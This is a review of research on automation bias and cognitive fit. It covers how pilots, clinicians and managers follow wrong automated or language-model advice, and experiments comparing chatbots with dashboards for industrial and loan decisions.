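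Some 56 of the 138 checks come from the two inferences that depend on something being absent. To conclude that a single rope carries a weight, the solver has to go through the whole list to make sure that no other rope does. Operators often face similar questions, such as "Is any other machine in worse condition?" They can answer reliably only after looking at all the machines, which is easier when a display shows them together.

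Diagrams also help people recognise patterns. A smooth curve, a peak or a sudden break stands out on a graph but is much harder to see in a table of the same coordinates.

Larkin and Simon took their counts from a model, not from timing people, and they don't claim that diagrams are always better. A diagram helps only if it groups the facts that people use together and the reader knows how to use it. A manager who has never learned to read a control chart gains little from being shown one. Scaife and Rogers add in *External Cognition* that researchers had found many benefits of graphics but had no clear account of the mental processes behind them.

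### Cognitive fit

Studies of graphs and tables had also produced conflicting results about which was better. Iris Vessey's cognitive fit theory, published in 1991, attributes the conflict to differences between the tasks. Graphs suit questions about relationships, such as whether downtime is rising faster on one machine than on another, while tables suit questions about particular values, such as how many hours a machine was offline on Tuesday. When the form matches the task, people can use similar mental processes for both, and there is "no need to transform the mental representation", as Vessey writes in a passage quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*. When they don't match, a manager has to convert what she reads before she can use it, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

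*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the idea with a year of bank deposits and withdrawals, shown as a graph or a table and used for spatial or textual tasks (illustrated in *Decision making with visualizations*). Participants preferred tables, but Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the format they want would do little for their performance, and that designers should study the task instead. This is a reason for caution about treating the popularity of chat assistants as evidence that they suit the work.

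*Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998) later applied the theory to maps. In its experiment, people with a map made faster and more accurate decisions than people with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. When adjacency didn't matter, people with the map were still faster but less accurate. Operators can therefore fail to notice that a format suits the task poorly, because it feels quick.

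Compact displays can also suit demanding tasks. Umanath and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, compared graphs and tables with schematic faces, in which each facial feature represents one variable. When participants had more information to deal with, they performed better with the faces than with graphs or tables. People seem able to take in a face as a whole, which suggests that a picture can convey an overall judgement of many variables at a glance. It would be much less useful for showing which variable had changed, or by how much.

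### What the theories predict about conversation

Figliè and colleagues extended both ideas to chat assistants. A dashboard keeps many items in view, while a conversation delivers them one after another and returns only what the user asked for. The companion study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, therefore bases the choice between them on how well each suits the task.

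Conversational interfaces should work well for simple look-ups. To find out how long Machine 4 was offline this week, the manager types one sentence and reads one number. With a dashboard, she has to find the right view, set the dates and locate the machine. She learns nothing from the search or the layout that she needs for this question.

A conversational interface should work less well when the manager has to compare many items. Six machines with six indicators each give 36 figures and 15 possible pairs of machines. If the assistant describes one machine per answer, by the sixth she will have to compare it with more figures than she can hold in working memory. Speech should make this worse than typing, because it leaves no transcript on the screen.

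Figliè and colleagues expected the assistant's advantages to shrink as tasks became more complex. The assistant could do the comparison itself, which might save more work on harder tasks, but they argued that users would still have to revisit earlier answers, combine information from several of them and verify conclusions whose basis they can't see. They also expected clearer differences in workload than in accuracy, and a greater disadvantage for dashboard users who were less skilled with data.

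Which prediction is right depends largely on whether the operator checks the answer. If she accepts "Machine 4" without checking, a complex question takes her no more effort than an easy one, and the assistant will seem most helpful when its answer most needs scrutiny. This would look like a success in an experiment that measured only effort and speed. The analogy with Larkin and Simon is also loose here, because their reader had to search the list herself, whereas an assistant does the searching and leaves the user the work of verifying what it found.

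Even with few items, the manager can miss something she didn't ask about. If she asks about downtime, she won't see the alarm rate, which she might have noticed on a dashboard.

These predictions apply to information in sentences, but a typed assistant can also print a table or chart. Much of the predicted difference then disappears, although the user still sees only the table or chart she requested. Experiments that compare the two kinds of interface have to account for this.

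### Crowded displays and context on request

Graphical displays can also hide context. A dashboard could mark all 590 of the detector's alerts as red dots on a floor plan without showing that 495 are false. Even if the base rate is on the screen, the operator may not find it among everything else. Figliè and colleagues describe a common account of information overload in which decisions get worse once the amount of information passes a threshold, because people struggle to set priorities and recall what they read earlier. Past that point, adding more context to the display could make the decision worse.

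Dialogue can avoid this problem by letting the operator start with a short answer and then ask how old the data are, which machine came second, or how many such alerts turn out to be real. She gets each part of the context when she wants it, in words she can understand, without searching through the rest. For someone who knows what to ask, this could be better than almost any fixed display.

Many operators won't know what context to ask for, though. Someone who believes that an alert is 95% likely to be real has no obvious reason to ask about base rates. If they do ask a follow-up question, the reply is another machine output with its own source, age and uncertainty. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when they could see more about how it worked, but that letting them choose the amount brought no improvement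 over a fixed setting. Choosing a display setting isn't the same as holding a conversation, but the finding gives designers little reason to assume that operators will request the context they need.

A designer can make the first answer include the facts that an operator is least likely to ask for, as in the cockpit assistant's warning about the wind. "Stop Machine 4; Machine 7 is almost level, and the data are three days old" takes a few seconds to say and includes the runner-up, how close the result was and the age of the data. The base rate and testing conditions usually stay the same from one alert to the next, so the operator could learn them in training, as long as someone tells her when they change.

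## Experiments on errors caused by automated advice

An operator who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so measuring how many errors the advice causes requires a second group that does the same task without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison, using a simulated flight. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details and describes four further studies that test why the errors happened.

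### A flight task with and without an aid

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also watched a map and several gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

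The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. Six times it gave no message, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The abstract of the 1999 Skitka paper emphasises that people without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true for the events on which the aid failed, but the paper also gives scores for the other events. The table's figures for wrong instructions are based on the reported error rate and subtraction.

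| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid handled about 11.2 more ordinary events correctly, but about 6.2 fewer of the 12 events on which the aid failed, for a net gain of about five. They would still have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

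The balance also depends on how often the aid fails. It gained users 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost them 0.516 for each one it didn't. If people behaved in the same way at every failure rate, the aid would stop being useful at a rate of

$$f = \frac{0.127}{0.127 + 0.516} \approx 0.20$$

or one event in five. In practice, people would probably trust such an unreliable aid less, so the true threshold could be higher.

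Students with the aid didn't find the task easier or report less effort, and their joystick tracking was no better. They underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So people can rely on a machine too much even when they underestimate its accuracy, and telling these students the correct figure could have made them more trusting.

### Why people followed the aid

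The students might have looked at the gauges and believed the computer anyway, or they might not have looked. The experiment recorded only their button presses, so it couldn't show which happened. This matters to designers because a clearer gauge can't help someone who doesn't look at it.

In a second experiment with the same flight task, Skitka tried several ways to make people check the aid's instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could verify the instructions, some that they must, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

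On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Training about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. This makes sense, because a trained operator can check an instruction she receives, but nothing prompts her to check when a message is missing.

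Three further studies gave students both the computer's report and the gauge readings, so they didn't have to check the gauges themselves. In the first, 70 students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They had to decide which engine to shut down, given stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Another 69 students judged a similar conflict in a car, and 61 judged one in a nuclear reactor. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students didn't favour the computer overall. They mostly chose the more reliable source.

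This result counts against a popular explanation, suggested in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), that people may obey a computer because they see it as an authority. If so, they should also have preferred the computer when they could read the gauges in the same paragraph. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions usually act before checking the other sources.

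The scenarios weren't a perfect test of this. The students had no joystick to operate and knew exactly how reliable each source was, so the bias may have disappeared because they had attention to spare. They also had a bias toward action. In the car and reactor studies, where only one of the two sources called for action, they tended to prefer that source, especially when acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. The same bias might have caused some of the wrong button presses in the flight task, since the aid usually recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed.

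Even so, the two sets of results suggest a practical distinction between telling people to look elsewhere, as with the word "Verify", and showing them the conflicting reading next to the computer's message, as in the scenarios. The factory assistant could show the conflict by replying, "Machine 4 was offline most of the week, but the shift log shows full production", while a wristband could at most remind the manager to check.

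### Pilots and the cost of not looking

Because students have little experience and nothing at stake, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco described by Aviation Today, the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, but later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but didn't apply it, which is a reason to be careful with professionals' own accounts of how they check machines.

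*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, which found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be because the experienced pilots had spent more years with alerting systems that worked.

Parasuraman and Manzey's influential 2010 account treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of attention. An operator with several tasks shifts her attention away from the one the machine handles. She then misses events that the machine fails to report and doesn't check the reports it makes. On this account, many commission errors happen before she has any conflicting information to consider.

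The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US scientific advisory body, notes that automation encourages this shift because its purpose is often to free people for other tasks. It also concludes that making a system more transparent helps only once someone is paying attention to it. This is a serious problem for an unobtrusive interface, which is meant to let the operator focus on something else.

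The pooled analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. Researchers now call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The committee adds that people are least prepared to take over from AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. It considers AI that helps people understand events the least likely to cause this problem. Giving the machine only part of the work improves people's awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough. Experiments have found that returning the task to the operator from time to time keeps people more engaged while they work manually and can improve overall performance.

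### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments are closer to the decision support covered here, because a clinician usually receives a judgement about a case rather than an instruction to press a button. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

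Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience helped the radiologists but did not reduce the pilots' omission errors, perhaps because a radiologist always has the image in front of her while a pilot has to notice that a message is missing.

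These drops don't show how much worse wrong advice was than no advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the drop came from losing the help of correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without advice. In that study, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while right advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure is probably a ratio of odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

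When an AI is rarely wrong, the harm from automation bias can be small compared with the AI's benefit. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias caused fewer than two mistakes in every 100 scans, compared with nearly 13 mistakes of all kinds without the AI. A hospital that counted only the mistakes caused by automation bias would conclude that the AI was dangerous, even though it prevented far more mistakes than it caused.

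### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model states its wrong answers fluently, often with reasons, so it might mislead professionals more than a bare rating does. Qazi and colleagues tested its effect in a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to write requests and how to evaluate the answers.

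Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

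Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did.

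The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not how flawed advice compares with no advice. Training didn't prevent the effect. It might have made the effect smaller, but every participant had the same training, so the trial couldn't measure this.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which changed what physicians saw alongside the advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals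 scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is encouraging for unobtrusive interfaces, because a traffic light takes almost no time to read. But the light might work less well against natural errors. When researchers insert an error into one model's answer, the models that check it are not especially likely to make the same mistake. In ordinary use, all four models could make the same mistake on a confusing case, and the light would be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show whether the light would work alone.

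*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant whose errors arose naturally. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

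The assistant also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often the two agreed by coincidence. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of physicians' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they couldn't. Only the 17-point difference could be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and it wasn't statistically significant. The study was small, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

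*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports another experiment with natural errors, in which physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's answer. When that answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The experiment gives little idea of how much damage the advice did, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900 and an unchanged answer isn't a case of harm.

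### Whether the older effects persist

Professionals still follow wrong advice from current kinds of AI, even after training. The size of the effect is harder to compare across studies because the researchers calculated their averages differently. This explains much of the gap between the 14-point drop in the first Qazi trial and the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in 1999.

The physicians' preferred diagnoses were right 14.4 percentage points less often in the group with flawed advice, before statistical adjustment. If this average covers all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three where both had good advice, the drop on the other three was about 29 points. If the 30% of physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, the drop among those who did was about 41 points, which is within the range that Dratsch and colleagues found in radiologists.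 This estimate is rough, because its assumptions could be wrong and it combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. But the trial is not strong evidence that professionals have become much better at rejecting wrong answers.

The two Qazi trials gave people wrong advice but didn't leave out alerts, so they can't show whether people using a modern monitoring system would also miss 41% of the events it failed to announce, as students did in the 1990s. That older figure is therefore still the most relevant one for wristbands, watches and other interfaces that are silent most of the time.

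### Error rates, stakes and interfaces in the laboratory

Experimenters have to make the advice wrong often enough to see enough errors. The aid failed on 12% of events in the flight experiment, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and half of the cases in the Qazi trials contained an error. An alerting system in service might fail once in 1,000 events. At that rate, Skitka and colleagues would have needed 120 participants with the aid, each working for over an hour, to observe 12 failures in total.

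A high error rate could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice one bad answer may check the next more carefully, so experiments may underestimate how often people follow rare errors. Planted errors may also be cruder or subtler than the ones a system makes naturally. An average over six cases, three of them wrong, is a poor guide to the overall effect of an AI that is wrong in one case out of 50.

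It is also unclear whether simulated stakes make these errors more or less common than real ones would. A student who misses a gauge in a simulation harms nobody, so she may not bother to look. A physician with a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, but she may also have less than the 12 minutes per case that the trial allowed. The errors still occur when the consequences are real. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates this with incidents involving cars, airliners and air defence.

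Most of these experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, or advice with none, and keep the interface the same. This is the bigger gap for choosing between a dashboard, a chat assistant and a wristband. Aviation Today mentions an exception in which 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. But the equipment had also done some of the crew's checking, so the difference can't be attributed only to the use of paper or a screen. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which ratings on several factors helped people more than a single score from zero to five, while reminding them that they were responsible for the decision didn't help.

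The format of a language model's answer may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists GPT-4's answers to 20 cases in different formats, without correcting the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched a single suggested diagnosis in 30.6% of cases. When the model listed five possibilities, they matched the first one in 80.0%. This difference could come from a few especially misleading cases, because GPT-4 didn't make the same errors in both formats. Its single diagnosis was wrong in five of the 20 cases, and the first item on its list was wrong in seven. To isolate the effect of the interface, an experimenter would have to put the same wrong answers into every version.

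## Experiments comparing conversation with graphical displays

Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot that answers managers' questions with a dashboard where managers find the answers themselves, using the same data for both. The chatbot saved the managers effort, most of all on a simple question. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave everyone the same AI advice on loans and changed only how the software explained it. When the advice was wrong, people who discussed it with a language model were less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who read the explanations on a dashboard.

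### Managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

Figliè and colleagues recruited managers from manufacturing and related industries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 234 who entered the main study, 134 gave usable results, 64 using a chatbot and 70 using a dashboard. The software assigned managers to an interface partly by chance and partly to keep the groups similar in their skill with data and their experience with dashboards and chatbots.

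All participants used the same invented year of factory records, which ended at 11:00 on 5 November 2025. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could fetch machine signals, alarms and maintenance records through a fixed set of functions. Parts of the dashboard's layout came from a product made by Zerynth, an industrial analytics company where one of the researchers holds a senior post.

The managers did three tasks, always in the same order. First, they had to look up the day in May when the factory used the most energy. Next, they had to rank the two cutting machines that would benefit most from powering down automatically when idle, which required comparing how long each machine sat idle and how much energy it used while idle. Finally, they had to choose three machines from different families, one each for a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew, with a list of indicators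 to check for each choice. The earlier example of Machine 4 comes from the maintenance part of this task.

To measure complexity in advance, the researchers used a formula that Wood published in 1986. It counts the pieces of information that each step requires, $TC_1$, and the links between steps, $TC_2$, and gives the links double weight:

$$TC = TC_1 + 2\,TC_2$$

The look-up needs three pieces of information in a single step, so it scores 3. The power-down task scores 7 + 2(1) = 9, and the three-crew task scores 19 + 2(6) = 31.

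| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Seconds: chatbot | Seconds: dashboard | Workload: chatbot | Workload: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 | 118 | 14 | 34 |
| Power-down | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 | 181 | 23 | 34 |
| Three crews | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 | 339 | 40 | 51 |

Accuracy here is a score from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best, not the share of managers who were right. The accuracy scores and times are predictions from the researchers' statistical models. The workload figures are approximate conversions to the NASA-TLX's 100-point scale from the narrower bands the researchers analysed.

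On the look-up task, the chatbot group was more accurate, under less strain and 37 seconds faster than the dashboard group, a saving of nearly a third. On the other two tasks, the chatbot group was 28 and 41 seconds slower, but these differences and those in accuracy could be due to chance. Across all three tasks combined, neither interface was reliably more accurate or faster.

The chatbot's advantage in workload fell from about 20 points on the look-up to about 11 on each of the harder tasks. On the scale of the statistical model, the gap in the hardest task was 0.775, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.291 to 1.259. Because that interval excludes zero, the results don't support the statement by Figliè and colleagues, in their discussion, that the advantage "disappeared" as complexity increased. They also call the accuracy difference on the look-up non-significant there, although the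 chatbot led by 7.7 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.4.

On the three-crew task, managers with the chatbot felt they were working less hard but did no better. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would see the lower perceived effort but not the lack of improvement.

### Complexity, practice and a task that defeated both groups

Figliè and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's advantages shrink as tasks become more complex, roughly as they had predicted from cognitive fit theory. They may be right, but practice could also explain the result. The tasks were in a fixed order because the later ones relied on terms and features that managers had met in the earlier ones. As the researchers acknowledge, managers had therefore had the most practice by the time they reached the most complex task.

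Practice may have affected the workload figures. Dashboard users reported about the same workload on the look-up as on the power-down task, even though the power-down task had three times the complexity score. They had completed a tutorial, but the look-up was their first real use of the dashboard, which took much more learning than the chatbot. Finding their way around it may have taken as much effort as the harder analysis a few minutes later.

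When the complexity score more than tripled again, from 9 to 31, the chatbot's workload advantage and the relative times barely changed. The advantage should have kept shrinking if complexity alone were reducing it. Practice would explain a large early drop followed by a plateau, and so would the change from looking up a fact to weighing alternatives. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people practise first, or by giving different groups the tasks in different orders.

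Accuracy on the three-crew task raises a separate problem. For each crew, the scoring ranked every machine and gave it a value $u$ between 1 for the best choice and 0 for the worst. It then combined the three choices:

$$\text{Score} = 0.75\,\frac{u_1+u_2+u_3}{3} + 0.25\,\min(u_1,u_2,u_3)$$

Suppose a manager chooses three of 11 machines, and they rank first, third and sixth for their crews. Their values are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is 0.75(0.767) + 0.25(0.5) = 0.70. Picking three machines at random would score about 0.43 on average, if the crews' rankings were unrelated and the final marks followed this formula directly. The rule about families would shift that figure a little, and managers who gave no answer after using the interface scored 0, which lowers the averages. Even so, with averages of 0.47 and 0.50, neither group seems to have done much better than guessing by this standard.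 The near tie is weak evidence that the two interfaces support complex decisions equally well. Ten minutes with either may have been too little, or sensible managers may have weighted the indicators differently from the researchers.

These scores also combine the managers' mistakes with the chatbot's. A poor answer could mean that GPT-4o compared the machines badly, that the manager asked the wrong question, or that the manager misread a good reply. The experiment did not collect managers' answers before they used the interface, so it can't show whether any of them abandoned a better idea of their own.

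The wording of the tasks probably also helped the chatbot. Of its 64 users, 29 pasted some of that wording into the chat at least once. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with the largest difference on the three-crew task, but their accuracy and workload were no different. The three-crew task already named the indicators for each crew and stated the rule about families, so pasting its wording gave GPT-4o a nearly complete specification. A manager at work has to write that specification herself, and deciding what to compare is much of the job. However, the people who pasted weren't a random group and may have been quicker in general.

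The researchers also expected the dashboard to be a greater handicap for managers who were less skilled with data. The planned comparison between high and low skill didn't confirm this for accuracy, time or workload. In a follow-up analysis, however, managers who rated their own skill as low scored 12.4 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard (interval 3.5 to 21.6), while the interface made no reliable difference for the others. This result is worth testing again, preferably with a test of chart reading instead of self-ratings, because people often misjudge their own ability.

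After each task, managers rated how willing they would be to act on information from the interface alone. The chatbot and dashboard groups gave similar ratings. When asked how willing they would be if they could also check the result with another analytical tool, the chatbot group was more willing to rely on it than the dashboard group. Managers may consider a chatbot's answer a good start that needs confirming. But the questions were new and untested, and they measured intentions rather than behavior.

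### Preferences and repeated use

The same research group had already run a smaller version of the comparison. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, 20 participants, 18 of them from computer science, used both a GPT-4o chatbot and Zerynth's dashboard. Each person did one look-up task and one problem-solving task with each interface. The problem-solving tasks scored 9 on Wood's formula, so they were all easier than the three-crew task.

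Participants were clearly faster with the chatbot on two of the four tasks and clearly more accurate on one. They reported less workload with it on all four, but the difference was statistically clear only on the first look-up. Ten people used each interface on any one task, so the experiment could have missed quite large effects.

The participants' preferences differed much more clearly between the chatbot and the dashboard than their performance did. Twelve rated the chatbot as more useful, and two the dashboard. If speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard, and the split was similar when they needed a direct answer. But when they needed to be confident in the result, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. For complex tasks, half wanted both.

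In interviews, participants said the dashboard let them see the figures behind a conclusion. With the chatbot, some repeated a question to see whether the answer stayed the same, and one became less confident when it changed. Repeating a question is easy but tests only consistency, because a model that misreads a column the same way each time will give the same wrong answer. Participants also had trouble with the dashboard. One zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back, and others had to keep notes because they couldn't see all the values they needed at once.

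People may also rate an interface differently once they know it well. Both papers cite a 2024 study by Liu, Rietz and Maedche in which people made decisions repeatedly with a conversational or a graphical interface. As the papers describe it, conversation required less learning at the start, but its advantage diminished with repeated use. Liu and colleagues suggest that conversation suits occasional users, while a graphical interface lets regular users build up skill. That fits the workload figures from the managers' experiment, which took a typical participant only 26 minutes. A maintenance manager who uses the same dashboard every day already knows it well, so the chatbot would probably save her less effort than it saved these participants.

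Older experiments found less benefit from conversation. In 2003, Speier and Morris compared text queries with a visual interface. People were more accurate with text on simple tasks but did better with the visual interface on complex ones, and they reported less workload with the visual interface overall. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues found that a chatbot took more mental effort to use than menus did. Figliè and colleagues, who found the opposite, suggest that the 2022 study tested a very different kind of system because it predated the wide use of generative AI chatbots. The effect of task complexity has been more consistent, with language doing best on the simple task in both 2003 and 2026.

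### Explaining loan advice by dashboard and chat

The managers' experiment can't show how people respond to wrong advice, because it didn't control what the chatbot told them. A study by He and colleagues, which did control the advice, had 306 participants judge ten loan applications, each described by 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a prediction from an AI model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

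The model's predictions were the same for everyone. The software could explain them in five ways. It could show how one feature affects predictions in general, which features counted most for this applicant, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, what the model would predict for an altered application, or the steps that led to its decision. Participants worked in one of five conditions:

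- The control group saw the prediction with no explanation.
- The dashboard group opened the explanations through a row of tabs.
- The scripted-chat group reached the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- A second scripted chat also steered people towards the three features that they had named as most important to their own first decision.
- The language-model group could type anything. GPT-4 chose a suitable explanation method, ran it and put the result into words.

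The researchers added the language-model condition as a follow-up, so their preregistered plan didn't cover it.

They used the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Self-reliance means keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice, and AI reliance means giving up a wrong answer for correct advice.

| Condition | Self-reliance | AI reliance | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
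| No explanation | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Scripted chat with steering | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people give up right answers more often. Self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 with the scripted chat, and 0.11 with the language-model chat. The difference between the dashboard and the language-model chat was statistically significant, but the difference between the dashboard and the scripted chat was not. The evidence against conversation therefore comes from the language-model chat, which allowed free typing and gave fluent replies.

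Only the scripted chat raised reliance on the AI significantly above the control group's 0.35. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, because gains from following correct advice roughly cancelled losses from following wrong advice. Every group also finished below 70%, the accuracy participants could have expected from copying the model every time, so the explanations did not help people improve on its advice.

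If the model was right on seven of the ten applications, only three could test a participant's self-reliance, and only if she had judged them correctly herself. Each person's score therefore depends on very few decisions. When a person and the model disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right, so the overall rate of switching should lie between the rates for right and wrong advice. In the control group, however, participants switched in 31% of all disagreements, while the separate averages imply 35% for right advice and 43% for wrong advice. Averaging person by person can produce this discrepancy, particularly if participants with no relevant cases count as zero. Comparisons between the groups are safer than any single figure because all the groups faced the same applications.

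The paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface gave users a better understanding of the AI system than the dashboard did, but the hypothesis tests did not support this. Participants' ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats, and the paper states that its hypothesis had no support. A more objective measure compared the three features that each participant named as most important with the model's own ranking. On this measure, people with the language-model chat did significantly worse than people with any of the other explanation interfaces. The claim of higher trust is similarly weak. Participants who saw the dashboard or a scripted chat found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but conversation had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

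### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works, such as a zip, in more detail than they do. In the loan task, a participant asks why the model rejected an applicant and gets a clear reply about credit history. She then feels that she understands the model, so she trusts it more, even when it is wrong. A language model could strengthen the illusion because its replies are fluent and fit the question.

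This would explain why participants who used the most flexible chat had the lowest self-reliance and the poorest understanding of which features the model used. Among participants who saw explanations, those who felt they understood the important features better also had lower self-reliance, with a correlation of −0.29. Self-reliance was also lower among those who found the explanations more useful, with a correlation of about the same size.

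But the objective measure of understanding had almost the same correlation with self-reliance, −0.30. People who knew which features mattered to the model also gave up more right answers, so false understanding can't fully explain the lower self-reliance. The measure is also an imperfect test of knowledge, since anyone who adopts the model's reasons as their own will score well on it. And people who were generally inclined to trust automation felt that they understood the system better and had lower self-reliance, so a trusting disposition could partly explain both.

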